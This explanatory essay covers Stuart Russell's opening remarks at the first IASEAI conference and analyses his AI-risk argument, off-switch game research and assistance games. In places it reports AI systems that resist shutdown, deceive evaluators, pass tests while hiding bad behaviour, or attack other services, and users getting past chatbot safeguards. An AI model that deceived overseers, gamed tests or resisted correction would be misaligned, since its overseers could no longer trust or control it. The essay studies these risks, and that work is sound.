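# Stuart Russell's opening remarks at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Paris, February 2025

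## What was the conference, and why did Russell open it?

On 6 February 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). He was the nonprofit's president and had chaired its steering committee. The conference, IASEAI '25, ran for two days at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental policy forum. It drew about 650 people, most of whom already worked on AI safety or ethics. Three days after it ended, the AI Action Summit began in the same city, the third in a series of meetings of governments and companies that had started at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In his opening remarks, Russell warned that humanity was committing itself to AI with no safety standards in place. The association closed the conference with a ten-point call to action.

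Russell teaches at the University of California's Berkeley campus and set up its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Stuart Russell*. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The Foresight Institute, which has hosted him as a speaker, says it is the most popular textbook in the field and is used at more than 1,500 universities. Many of the people now building AI therefore learned the subject from his textbook, but he thinks they are building it the wrong way. His later book, *Human Compatible*, is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

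The machines he has in mind are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across practically all intellectual tasks. He thinks AGI is dangerous because of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want. In his July talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gave the example of a machine with the objective of preventing climate change, which it achieves by eliminating the people who cause it. The machine does what its designers specified, but they left out almost everything else they cared about.

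### From a steering committee to an association

Russell gave the July 2024 talk to fellow safety researchers at a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, and he ended by complaining that the field was badly organised. FAR.AI and his own centre each held a meeting, and a few workshops ran alongside the big AI conferences, but the field had no global conference and no body that could speak or lobby for it.

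Russell wanted three new kinds of organization. The first was an international association for AI safety. The second was a research institute "of truly global scale and funding levels", because governments' AI safety institutes were set up to act as gatekeepers, and somebody still had to work out how to make AI that was safe to begin with. The third was companies that would build AI with mathematical proof of its safety, on a scale comparable to that of the companies building unsafe AI. He hoped to have news of all three by the end of the year.

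The association, at least, was already under way when he said this. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has since joined it, says the steering committee under Russell dates from May 2024 and the association was legally incorporated that November. According to CDAC Network, the Bletchley Park summit had raised hopes that governments would cooperate on AI, and when those hopes faded, the founders wanted a civil-society voice that did not depend on governments staying interested. Russell had said something similar in July, when he complained of "what seems to be a successful attempt" to remove safety as a topic from the summit series. The first conference was probably held in Paris on the Thursday and Friday before the heads of state arrived because that was a good place and time to try to get safety back on the agenda.

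The association's stated purpose is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". It plans to do this by influencing policy, supporting research, explaining the issues and bringing together people who share the aim. "Guaranteed" is a strong word for a mission statement, but it is characteristic of Russell, who had told his audience in July that they needed formal mathematical guarantees and that testing a finished system and patching its faults was hopeless.

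In the July talk Russell spoke only of an association "for AI safety", but its name also included "ethical" by the time it incorporated. The two adjectives roughly match two research communities. People in AI safety mostly worry about losing control of very capable systems, while people in AI ethics mostly study harms that existing systems already do, such as discrimination, disinformation and damage to the environment. The founders probably named both because they wanted the association to speak for the whole field. The two concerns also overlap in practice. For instance, a chatbot that passes itself off as a person is both a safety problem and an ethical one.

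### Money and organisation

The association's largest donor on public record is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), records $1.85 million for general support. The institute published it on 1 February, five days before Russell spoke. A second notice with the same title (2026), published on 17 July, records $1.95 million, also for general support.

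The association takes no corporate gifts, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of an online question session that Russell held in January 2026. If the summary is right, the rule keeps AI companies from buying influence, but it does not make the association neutral. Its main known funder, the Future of Life Institute, has firm views of its own. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a keynote at IASEAI '25 arguing against building AGI at all. Shared conviction could easily explain both the grant and the invitation, but a sceptic of the association's positions would want to know about the connection.

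The rule also covers only money, so people who work for companies can take part in the association. Its council, which develops its policies and steers its work, has a community committee whose members include Francesca Rossi of IBM and two researchers from the AI company Hugging Face, Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell. Other members come from charities and research institutes. One of them, CDAC Network's director Helen McElhinney, also chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them.

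The council divides its work into community, research, policy and education. Going into 2026, it narrowed about 50 proposals to a set of concrete goals, which Stellar Moments summarises. In research, the association wants mathematical frameworks that can support guarantees about how a system behaves, including ways to state formally what a user wants. In education, it wants the public to understand the risks better, since Russell thinks public opinion already leans towards caution and lacks only an organised outlet. The community goal is more members and participation.

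The association's longest list of goals concerns policy. It wants people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and to have their conversations with AI kept private and out of training data. It wants rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them. It also backs "red lines", clearly defined behaviours that an AI system must never show, with proof of compliance required before the system is used. On autonomous weapons, the council has considered a binding principle for the association's own members, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors may not take part in executions. The list reflects both the "safe" and the "ethical" in the association's name, since it includes self-replicating software and emotionally manipulative toys, two subjects from quite different literatures.

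CDAC Network puts the association's membership at more than 2,000. Stellar Moments counted 136 affiliated organisations in January 2026, including Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It also says the association runs "entirely on volunteers", which seems somewhat inconsistent with two grants of nearly $2 million and an interim executive director, but may be true of the council and the working groups.

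UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific body, co-hosted a second conference in Paris in February 2026. Russell spoke there too, as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reported. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

### Two days at the OECD

The first conference was free to attend, but by invitation only. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's announcement, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, applicants had to send a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, and the organisers chose whom to invite from among them. Everyone else could watch the livestream, which the OECD advertised on its events page. The livestream may explain why attendance figures differ so widely. CDAC Network writes of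 "thousands of participants", whereas one attendee put the number at about 650, which is much more plausible for a conference centre.

The conference had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize the previous autumn, gave his keynote remotely. He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand language in much the way people do. He then said that copies of an AI system can share trillions of bits at once, an advantage over people, who can pass on knowledge only in small pieces. He concluded from this that AI will overtake us, which he called "very scary".

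Other speakers were more worried about who owns the technology than about how capable it becomes. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand, summarises several of the talks. It reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the main problems with AI are sociopolitical. He said that companies' interests diverge from society's and that better engineering will not change this. The journalist Maria Ressa blamed online platforms for rewarding lies and told the AI people in her audience that they were partly responsible. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research warned that more efficient models may consume more energy overall because people will use them more.

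Tegmark's keynote was the most direct attack on AGI. He argued that narrower "tool AI" could deliver the benefits people want, such as better healthcare, and that nobody knows how to control anything more general. Mitchell reached a similar conclusion from the ethics side. According to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's write-up, she told the conference that fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, argued that there is a clear technical path to misalignment. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, by an attendee from the research firm Forrester, reports that the leading experts overwhelmingly agreed that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it.

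That agreement is less impressive given who attended. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), a report by an advocacy group that sent a representative, described the attendees as mainly people already committed to AI safety. Forrester noted that the businesses that buy AI were "conspicuously absent". Policymakers seem to have been scarce as well. The attendee who gave the figure of 650 had heard, but not checked, that only a couple of those people had any government affiliation.

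A reply, apparently from someone familiar with the organisers' plans, accepted the criticism as fair and explained that the organisers had secured funding only in late 2024, while senior officials often fill their calendars months ahead. The conference was also new and had to compete with other events in Paris that week. The dates support this explanation, since the association incorporated in November and had little time to get ministers to a meeting in February. International bodies were better represented than national governments. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) announced its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker, and the United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave a keynote. Knott asks in the slides how the content of side events like this one was supposed to get into the agreements that the leaders signed. This was a difficulty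 for a conference timed to influence a summit, because so few officials were present.

### What Russell said at each end

Russell spoke at both the start and the end of the conference. Forrester reports that it opened with his warning. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists him as giving the closing statement, and SCTY says he concluded with calls to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. His best-known line from the event, that highly capable AI is likely to be "the biggest event in human history", belongs with the closing remarks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes it alongside the call to action but doesn't make clear whether he said it on stage or supplied it for the written statement.

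The association recorded the sessions, and ICT4Peace directed its readers to the recordings on the association's website, recommending Russell's contribution along with Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's. The strongest written evidence of what Russell said that morning is Forrester's account, which quotes two sentences of the opening remarks and paraphrases a comparison with an aeroplane.

His reasoning has to come from other sources. AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), an interview the news agency published on the day the conference opened, shows what he was pressing for that week. The July 2024 talk gives the argument at much greater length and in his own words. Both are good evidence of what he thought, but neither can establish that he repeated any particular point in Paris.

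## How did Russell describe the risk, and does his argument hold?

Russell told the conference that humanity has two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one "with no AI at all". Forrester quotes him as adding, "We are currently pursuing a third option", which is AI that nobody has shown to be safe. He then said that the entire human race was about to board an aeroplane that had to stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place.

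In the July 2024 talk, Russell had offered a similar choice. Either AI would be provably beneficial, meaning its designers could show mathematically that it benefits people, or we would have to take "the DUNE option", named after the novels in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines, and do without computers altogether. He doesn't want a world without AI. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he told an Oxford audience three weeks after the Paris conference that AGI could raise world GDP tenfold and provide cheap, individual healthcare and teaching.

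He blames competition for the third option. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he said in February 2026 that the head of each main AI company wants to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its head.

Russell expanded the aeroplane comparison in late 2025, in Whitworth's interview with him, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He said the plane "has to work perfectly for ever", although nobody has tried or tested it. Engineers can inspect an ordinary aeroplane after it lands. If it crashes, investigators can find out why, and other people go on flying in safer planes. None of this is possible when everyone is on the same flight and it never lands.

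"No safety standards" was an exaggeration. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and Russell himself told Whitworth that China makes developers submit their systems to rigorous government testing. He probably meant that no government made developers show that the risk of losing control was acceptably small. According to The New World, he wants them to show this before anyone puts a product into use.

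The blog post *IASEAI’25 vs. The AI Action Summit* (Danaylov, 2025) quotes Russell as warning that "Unaligned AI is a threat greater than nuclear weapons". Forrester, SCTY and the Schwartz Reisman Institute also covered his remarks, but none of them reports this line. According to the NZ Herald, Russell had told an interviewer some years earlier that autonomous weapons were "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons", but he was referring to small armed drones. Danaylov may have quoted him correctly or may have confused the two claims, so the line is best treated as Danaylov's report rather than a confirmed quotation.

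### The argument step by step

The remarks that Forrester quotes are mostly a conclusion. Russell has given the reasoning at length elsewhere, and it has four steps:

1. Intelligence gives power.
2. Machines may become more intelligent than people.
3. Such machines could have goals that conflict with ours.
4. People would therefore have to keep control of them, and would have to do so indefinitely.

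People have power over other species because they are more intelligent. In the July talk, Russell quoted Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect machines to take control. He explained it with the same reasoning, that a machine more intelligent than us will be more powerful too.

In an interview with Bello (2024), *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, Russell said that a dangerous system would need long-term planning as well as some way to affect the world. He therefore accepts part of the objection that a brilliant system with no access to the world is harmless. But he pointed out that AI systems already have internet access, bank accounts, email and social media, so planning was the missing part. Chess programs already beat people, but chess has fixed rules, few pieces and a board that both players can see. Russell worries about machines that can plan something far harder, such as the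 Olympics.

The second step is the least controversial among AI researchers, who disagree more about when it will happen than about whether it will. Russell adds an economic reason to expect it. He estimates that AGI would have a cash value of at least about $15 quadrillion, which makes even a trillion-dollar data centre look cheap. He expects that stopping or changing direction will become harder as AGI gets closer.

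He offers two routes to the third step. One is the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food, drink and family. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a person specifies an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview he gave that autumn, explains why this worked for so long. The designers of a robot that can only drive around a laboratory can foresee almost everything it might do when they send it to the lift. They can't do this for a robot with far more abilities, so anything they forgot to mention is at risk.

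In slides from one of his earlier lectures, hosted by TU Wien, Russell notes that the third wish in such stories is to undo the first two. A powerful machine might not let people undo their instructions. It can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off, so almost any objective gives it a reason to prevent this. A badly worded instruction could therefore lead to a loss of control.

The other route is imitation. Developers train language models to reproduce what people write, and people write in pursuit of goals. Russell argues that the simplest way for a model to imitate goal-driven behaviour is to acquire goals. The model would then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve them. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which he calls a perfectly normal goal for a human and a perfectly deviant one for a machine.

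This is the weakest part of the argument, because it shows only that harmful goals are likely, and a model that learns ambition from people might also learn decency from them. But there is now some evidence for it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. Russell said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Earlier that year OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When AIhub (2026) asked several academics whether this counted as "rogue AI", the computer scientist Tom Dietterich thought that in some sense it did, and compared it to a program that damages a file system before anyone can stop it. Both cases support the third step, but people were still able to deal with these systems, and neither case shows how well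 people could control a much more capable one.

Russell can't say how a disaster would happen. He suggested to Whitworth that a superintelligent system might suck the heat out of the atmosphere and freeze everyone in 20 minutes, which is pure speculation. His argument doesn't depend on that scenario, though. Someone playing against a much better chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which move will beat them.

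### How long is forever?

The fourth step is the aeroplane that never lands. Suppose that the chance of an irreversible disaster is $p_1$ in the first year, $p_2$ in the second and so on, each given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving $n$ years is then

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The figures below are illustrations. They are neither estimates of the real risk nor Russell's own calculations.

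| Yearly risk of disaster | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% at first, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 93% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 million every year | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

A constant risk of 0.1% a year makes disaster certain eventually, though over one lifetime it is nearly tolerable. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year is much safer in the long run. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. In the third row they don't, so the chance of survival also falls toward zero, but so slowly that it hardly matters.

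Russell is therefore right that "forever" changes the problem. He goes too far when he says the plane must work perfectly, since the risk can start above zero as long as it keeps falling fast enough. The risk might not fall, though. Engineers would learn something from each safe year, but if each year also brought a more capable system, those lessons might not apply to it. For the risk to halve every year, safety research would have to stay ahead of capability all the time.

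A 98% chance of survival also means a 2% chance of extinction, far more than Russell would accept. He told Whitworth that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If he meant this as a yearly figure, his limit is low enough to solve the problem of "forever" for most practical purposes, as the last row of the table shows.

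He then said that today's systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". This doesn't fit the 10% to 25% estimates by company heads that Whitworth cites. Even 10% exceeds a limit of one in 100 million by a factor of ten million, the figure that The New World gives. The estimates are guesses about a total risk, so comparing them with a yearly limit is rough at best. But they would have to be too high by an enormous margin for the risk to meet his standard.

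### Guarantees and weapons

In his interview with AFP, Russell said governments should demand "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. A developer could offer statistics or a mathematical proof, as long as others could check it. His reason, as in his talks, was that systems much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction.

Most of the interview was about weapons. Google had just dropped its commitment not to work on AI for weapons and surveillance. Russell said Google had adopted the policy because its employees revolted, and was now overriding them along with most of the public. He thought Google wanted a better bargaining position with the new US administration, which had removed its predecessor's AI rules. He didn't think the motive was money, since the military market for AI is tiny compared with the consumer and business markets.

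The weapons that worry Russell most are small and cheap. A terrorist group could buy them by the million and order them to kill everyone of a certain age, sex, ethnic group or religion. He said about 75 countries had developed or were using remotely piloted weapons, and most were thinking about how to make them fully autonomous. But more than 100 countries had declared their opposition, and he saw a good chance of a United Nations resolution calling for a ban.

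This danger is separate from the one in the aeroplane comparison. It doesn't require AGI or misalignment, because the weapons would do what their owners wanted. But Google's decision is relevant to the claim about "forever". Google made a safety promise under pressure from its staff and withdrew it when the politics changed. Control that relies on such promises is unlikely to last for centuries.

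### Does it matter when AGI arrives?

At Oxford, three weeks after the opening remarks, Russell rejected many experts' prediction that AGI would arrive within a decade, saying "this is not true". Cheng records two reasons. Existing models turned an input into an output and couldn't take time to think about a hard question. They also needed exponentially more training data, and there was not much good text left. Someone who had heard only the opening remarks might assume that Russell expected AGI very soon.

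The first reason was already out of date, because OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, both available by then, reason through a problem before they answer and can spend longer on a harder one. Russell had already told Bello in July 2024 that, from what he was hearing, systems in the lab could make plans with hundreds of steps, carry them out and revise them when something went wrong.

The second reason is true, but it mattered less than Russell expected because developers found ways to improve models without much new human text. The main one is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. When Russell spoke to Whitworth in late 2025, he still thought that language models might have reached "pretty much the plateau", but they improved rapidly throughout 2026. By November 2026 he was warning that freely downloadable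 models could within a year become a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, thinks the field already has the basic template for AGI, as the Wright brothers had the basic template for an aeroplane. Russell said in July 2024 that he disagreed, and that language models might be a detour. Developments so far fit Norvig's view better.

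Russell's doubt came partly from the strange mistakes that capable systems make. He told Bello that some Go programs play far above the human champion's level but fail to recognise certain groups of stones, so ordinary amateurs can regularly beat them. He took this as a sign that people overestimate what such systems understand. But it is hardly reassuring about safety, since a machine could be superhuman at most things and still fail in a way nobody had predicted.

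His mistakes about timing don't undermine his argument, which depends only on AGI arriving eventually. He told Whitworth that there was a 75% chance the AI investment bubble would burst, and that he hoped for a decade's respite in which to redirect the technology. If AGI arrived late, people would have more time to work out how to keep control, but they would still have to do it. The date matters much more for policy, since it would be odd to say that we were about to board the plane if AGI were a century away.

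### Are there really only two futures?

An obvious objection is that Russell left out most of the possibilities. At the same conference, Max Tegmark argued for "tool AI", and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, also favoured highly constrained systems, according to SCTY. Russell had himself suggested something similar in the July talk, where he described "formal oracles", systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. They couldn't lie or manipulate anyone, and he thought they would be fairly easy to prove safe. He called them "a third option", the same phrase he used in Paris for the course he was warning against.

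Russell could answer that limited AI belongs in the first future, because a system with reliable limits is safe. His claim would then hold, but it would be less striking. If "safe and ethical AI" includes everything from a theorem prover to a superintelligence that people can trust, the choice is only between safe AI and no AI, which doesn't help anyone decide which kind of AI to build.

Gradual correction is a more serious alternative. The Center for AI Policy suggested after the conference that oversight could evolve along with the technology, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Most technologies, including aviation, became safe this way. Russell would answer that we can learn from an accident only if we survive it and are still in charge afterwards. Gradual correction is therefore enough only if smaller failures give a clear warning before an irreversible one, and someone acts on it.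 The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra counts in favour of gradual correction. But Russell told Whitworth that the head of one AI company expected no effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

Russell himself has moved somewhat towards correction. In the interview that InternetUA summarises, he said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" because it suggests that people could match a machine's goals perfectly to their own and then leave it to run, which he considers unattainable. In his preferred design, the assistance game, the machine remains unsure what people want and keeps learning it from them.

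### The sceptics across town

While Russell was speaking at the OECD, Michael Jordan, another Berkeley professor and a leading figure in machine learning, was telling a different audience that the whole idea of AGI was a distraction. Jordan was opening the AI, Science and Society conference, held on the same two days, 6 and 7 February 2025, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, just outside the city. The OECD also co-organised a session there, according to its page *Thresholds for Frontier AI*.

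Jordan called the plan to build a super-AGI from all of humanity's knowledge "nonsense", according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*. He said AI would not "break the secret of human intelligence for now", and that the race to build the biggest language model wasn't feasible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the same conference that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He pointed out that a four-year-old has already taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have from text.

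This objection to Russell is weaker than it sounds. He too doubted that larger language models would lead to AGI, and "for now" does not rule out eventual danger. LeCun even said that future systems should be controllable and "safe by design", which is close to what Russell wants. Progress since then has also made it harder to dismiss AGI as a fantasy.

Jordan made a better point about priorities, which one can accept even if AGI is coming. He complained that the field had no vision for what to do with the technology, and argued that it should work with economists to design systems and markets that benefit people collectively.

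### Future harms and present ones

Participants at Russell's conference disagreed more about how much attention AGI deserved than about whether it was possible. One group worried mainly about losing control of future systems, while the other wanted harms already under way to get at least equal weight. According to Knott, Maria Ressa argued that a broken online information system was leading democracies to elect autocrats. Philip Chetwynd of Agence France-Presse called the emergency in that system "existential". Kate Crawford wanted regulators to demand a full account of the energy that AI companies use. Joseph Stiglitz saw inequality as the danger and trillion-dollar companies as evidence that regulation had failed.

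None of this contradicts Russell. Stiglitz's complaint resembles the King Midas problem, because a company that pursues profit ignores whatever its accounts leave out. But Stiglitz was more pessimistic about the remedy, and said that aligning such companies with society was "essentially impossible". If so, a proof that a machine will obey its owner solves only part of the problem, because the owner's interests may conflict with everyone else's.

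The two groups do compete for money and politicians' time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about existential risk, told the conference that even low-probability risks need serious attention when the result could be catastrophic. That is reasonable, but extinction is so much worse than any other harm that even a small chance of it can outweigh everything else on the agenda. People who work on disinformation or energy use can see that they would lose every such comparison, however strong the evidence for their own concerns.

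Russell doesn't apply the argument that strictly. He spent most of his AFP interview on weapons that people could build now, and he told Whitworth that even a safe superintelligence might leave people without a purpose. He has asked others to describe how such a society would work, and says nobody has been able to.

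## What would count as safe enough for Russell, and can it be done?

Developers would have to solve what Russell calls the control problem to give the "cast-iron guarantees" he demands. He told Bello in July 2024 that solving it means making sure AI systems "never act in ways that are contrary to human interests". No company can guarantee this for the systems it sells today. Russell blames the technology that companies have chosen, and he has spent more than a decade looking for a better one.

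### Giant birds

In his talk that same month, Russell objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems simply turn up and researchers then have to fix them, as if they had arrived on an alien spaceship. He wants AI to be "safe by construction". Engineers would build it from parts they understand, combined in ways they understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as they would a nuclear power plant. If they did this properly, he said, they wouldn't have to test it at all.

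He illustrated the industry's mistake with an invented history of aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flights, investors lost interest in engines and put their money into breeding larger and larger birds. When the birds reached a wingspan of 150 to 200 feet, they could carry passengers, and the breeders asked the US aviation regulator to certify them. The regulator replied that in all the tests the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and told the breeders to come back with proof of safety. Instead, they lobbied Congress to get rid of the rules.

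Russell says AI companies argue that they can't make high-confidence statements about safety, so a law requiring such statements would let China win. He answers that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that the rest of the human race shouldn't have to bear the consequences. That is a good reason not to exempt them, but the story is funny only because we know that aeroplanes work. Nobody has yet built the AI equivalent of the aeroplane, and Russell admitted that he couldn't tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy something provably safe instead.

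Not all of his other comparisons favour construction over testing. In 2024 he cited both airworthiness certificates and clinical trials as models for AI, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Clinical trials are tests, and regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Someone could therefore accept the comparison with medicine and ask only for much better testing of AI.

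Showing that a system meets Russell's standard would take an impractical amount of testing. If a system runs for $n$ years without a disaster, and the risk is the same and independent each year, we can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about $3/n$. To show that the risk is below one in 100 million, the looser of the two limits he gave Whitworth, we would need about 300 million years without a disaster. Developers could run many copies at once, but the copies would share the same faults, and a failed test might be the disaster itself.

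*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives two more reasons for doubting tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The paper uses bridges to show what theory can do. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the forces better, they got the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

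Tests can still show that a system is dangerous. In February 2026 Russell told the association's second conference that AI systems' behaviour and test results were "flashing warning signals" that should make policymakers act, The Star reported.

### The off-switch game

Russell's main proposal for a safer design is the assistance game, which avoids the King Midas problem by leaving the machine unsure what people want. He considers the off switch the central issue. Lusinchi (2025), in *AI's Fast-Forward Button*, reports that Anca Dragan warned at the Paris conference that a kill switch doesn't guarantee safety, since a misaligned system may resist it. Dragan and Russell had worked on this problem together in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

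In their game, a machine is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the machine off. Suppose the machine calculates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$
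- Switching itself off: $0$
- Asking a person who knows the answer: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$

Asking is best because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. The machine doesn't need a separate rule to make it obey, because its goal is to benefit the person, and she switches it off only when that is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is the best choice whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, as long as the person never makes a mistake.

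People do make mistakes, though. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is good, and suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

$$10p(1-\varepsilon) - 20(1-p)\varepsilon.$$

In the original example, asking is worth $6 - 14\varepsilon$. If she is wrong 10% of the time, it is worth 4.6. If she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the machine does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. The results are more worrying when the machine is already confident that the action is good.

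| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a person who never errs | Error rate above which asking is not the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by asking, and if the person makes even rare mistakes, asking is worse than acting. Sometimes we want a machine to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine that is certain and wrong would ignore an adult for the same reason.

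They also derive a general formula for the advantage of asking, $\Delta$, when the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the person's decisions are well informed. The second term is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

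*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers have to strike in how uncertain they make a machine. A machine that is too certain, and knows that people are irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off. But one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

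### Does the proof survive real people?

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants doesn't guarantee that it will defer to her. He adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. That is a small margin, since she might lie about what she wants or deceive herself.

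Neth's more important objection is about the machine's starting beliefs. The assistance game was supposed to spare designers the impossible job of writing down human preferences correctly. But if people can make mistakes, whether the machine defers to them depends on its starting beliefs about their preferences, which are probably just as hard to get right. Suppose the machine has a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange forever. If it were confident enough that people would approve, it would go ahead without asking.

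Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove AI beneficial faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions about the machine and the people it serves allow an impressive proof, but real machines and people may not satisfy them, and little follows from weaker, more realistic assumptions. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI can be "provably" beneficial, but less of one for the design, and Neth accepts that teaching machines our preferences as we go along may still be a good idea.

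Russell's own group has found a failure that can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer has an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Running the wrong code loses 5 points on the old system, because the system crashes, but only 1 point on the new one. The best strategy is for the assistant to ask before running new-system code but to run old-system code without asking, even though the user may have the new system. This strategy averages 1.75 points, compared with 1 point if the assistant always asks.

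The user could safely make every decision if the assistant told her everything it knew. It could easily do that with two kinds of code, but a machine that knew far more than any person couldn't explain everything. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information sometimes makes the machine defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a machine with other ways to learn what people want might disable its off switch, use those instead, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the machine gets its information as well as on how uncertain it is.

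### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person builds.

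An assistant trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning hardly helped. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. The researchers therefore trained a new system to predict the plan and the person's next move, and to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a Go program does. This worked far better. When the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

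Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 4.0 to an expert human helper and 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate one, a method similar to an early stage in training a chatbot. This is good evidence that assistance games can work with many more goals than before. But a house plan is an exact objective, and people have exact objectives for hardly anything else they want. According to Cheng, Russell asked at Oxford in February 2025 whether a machine should follow the preferences of its designer, its user or everybody, and how much future generations should count.

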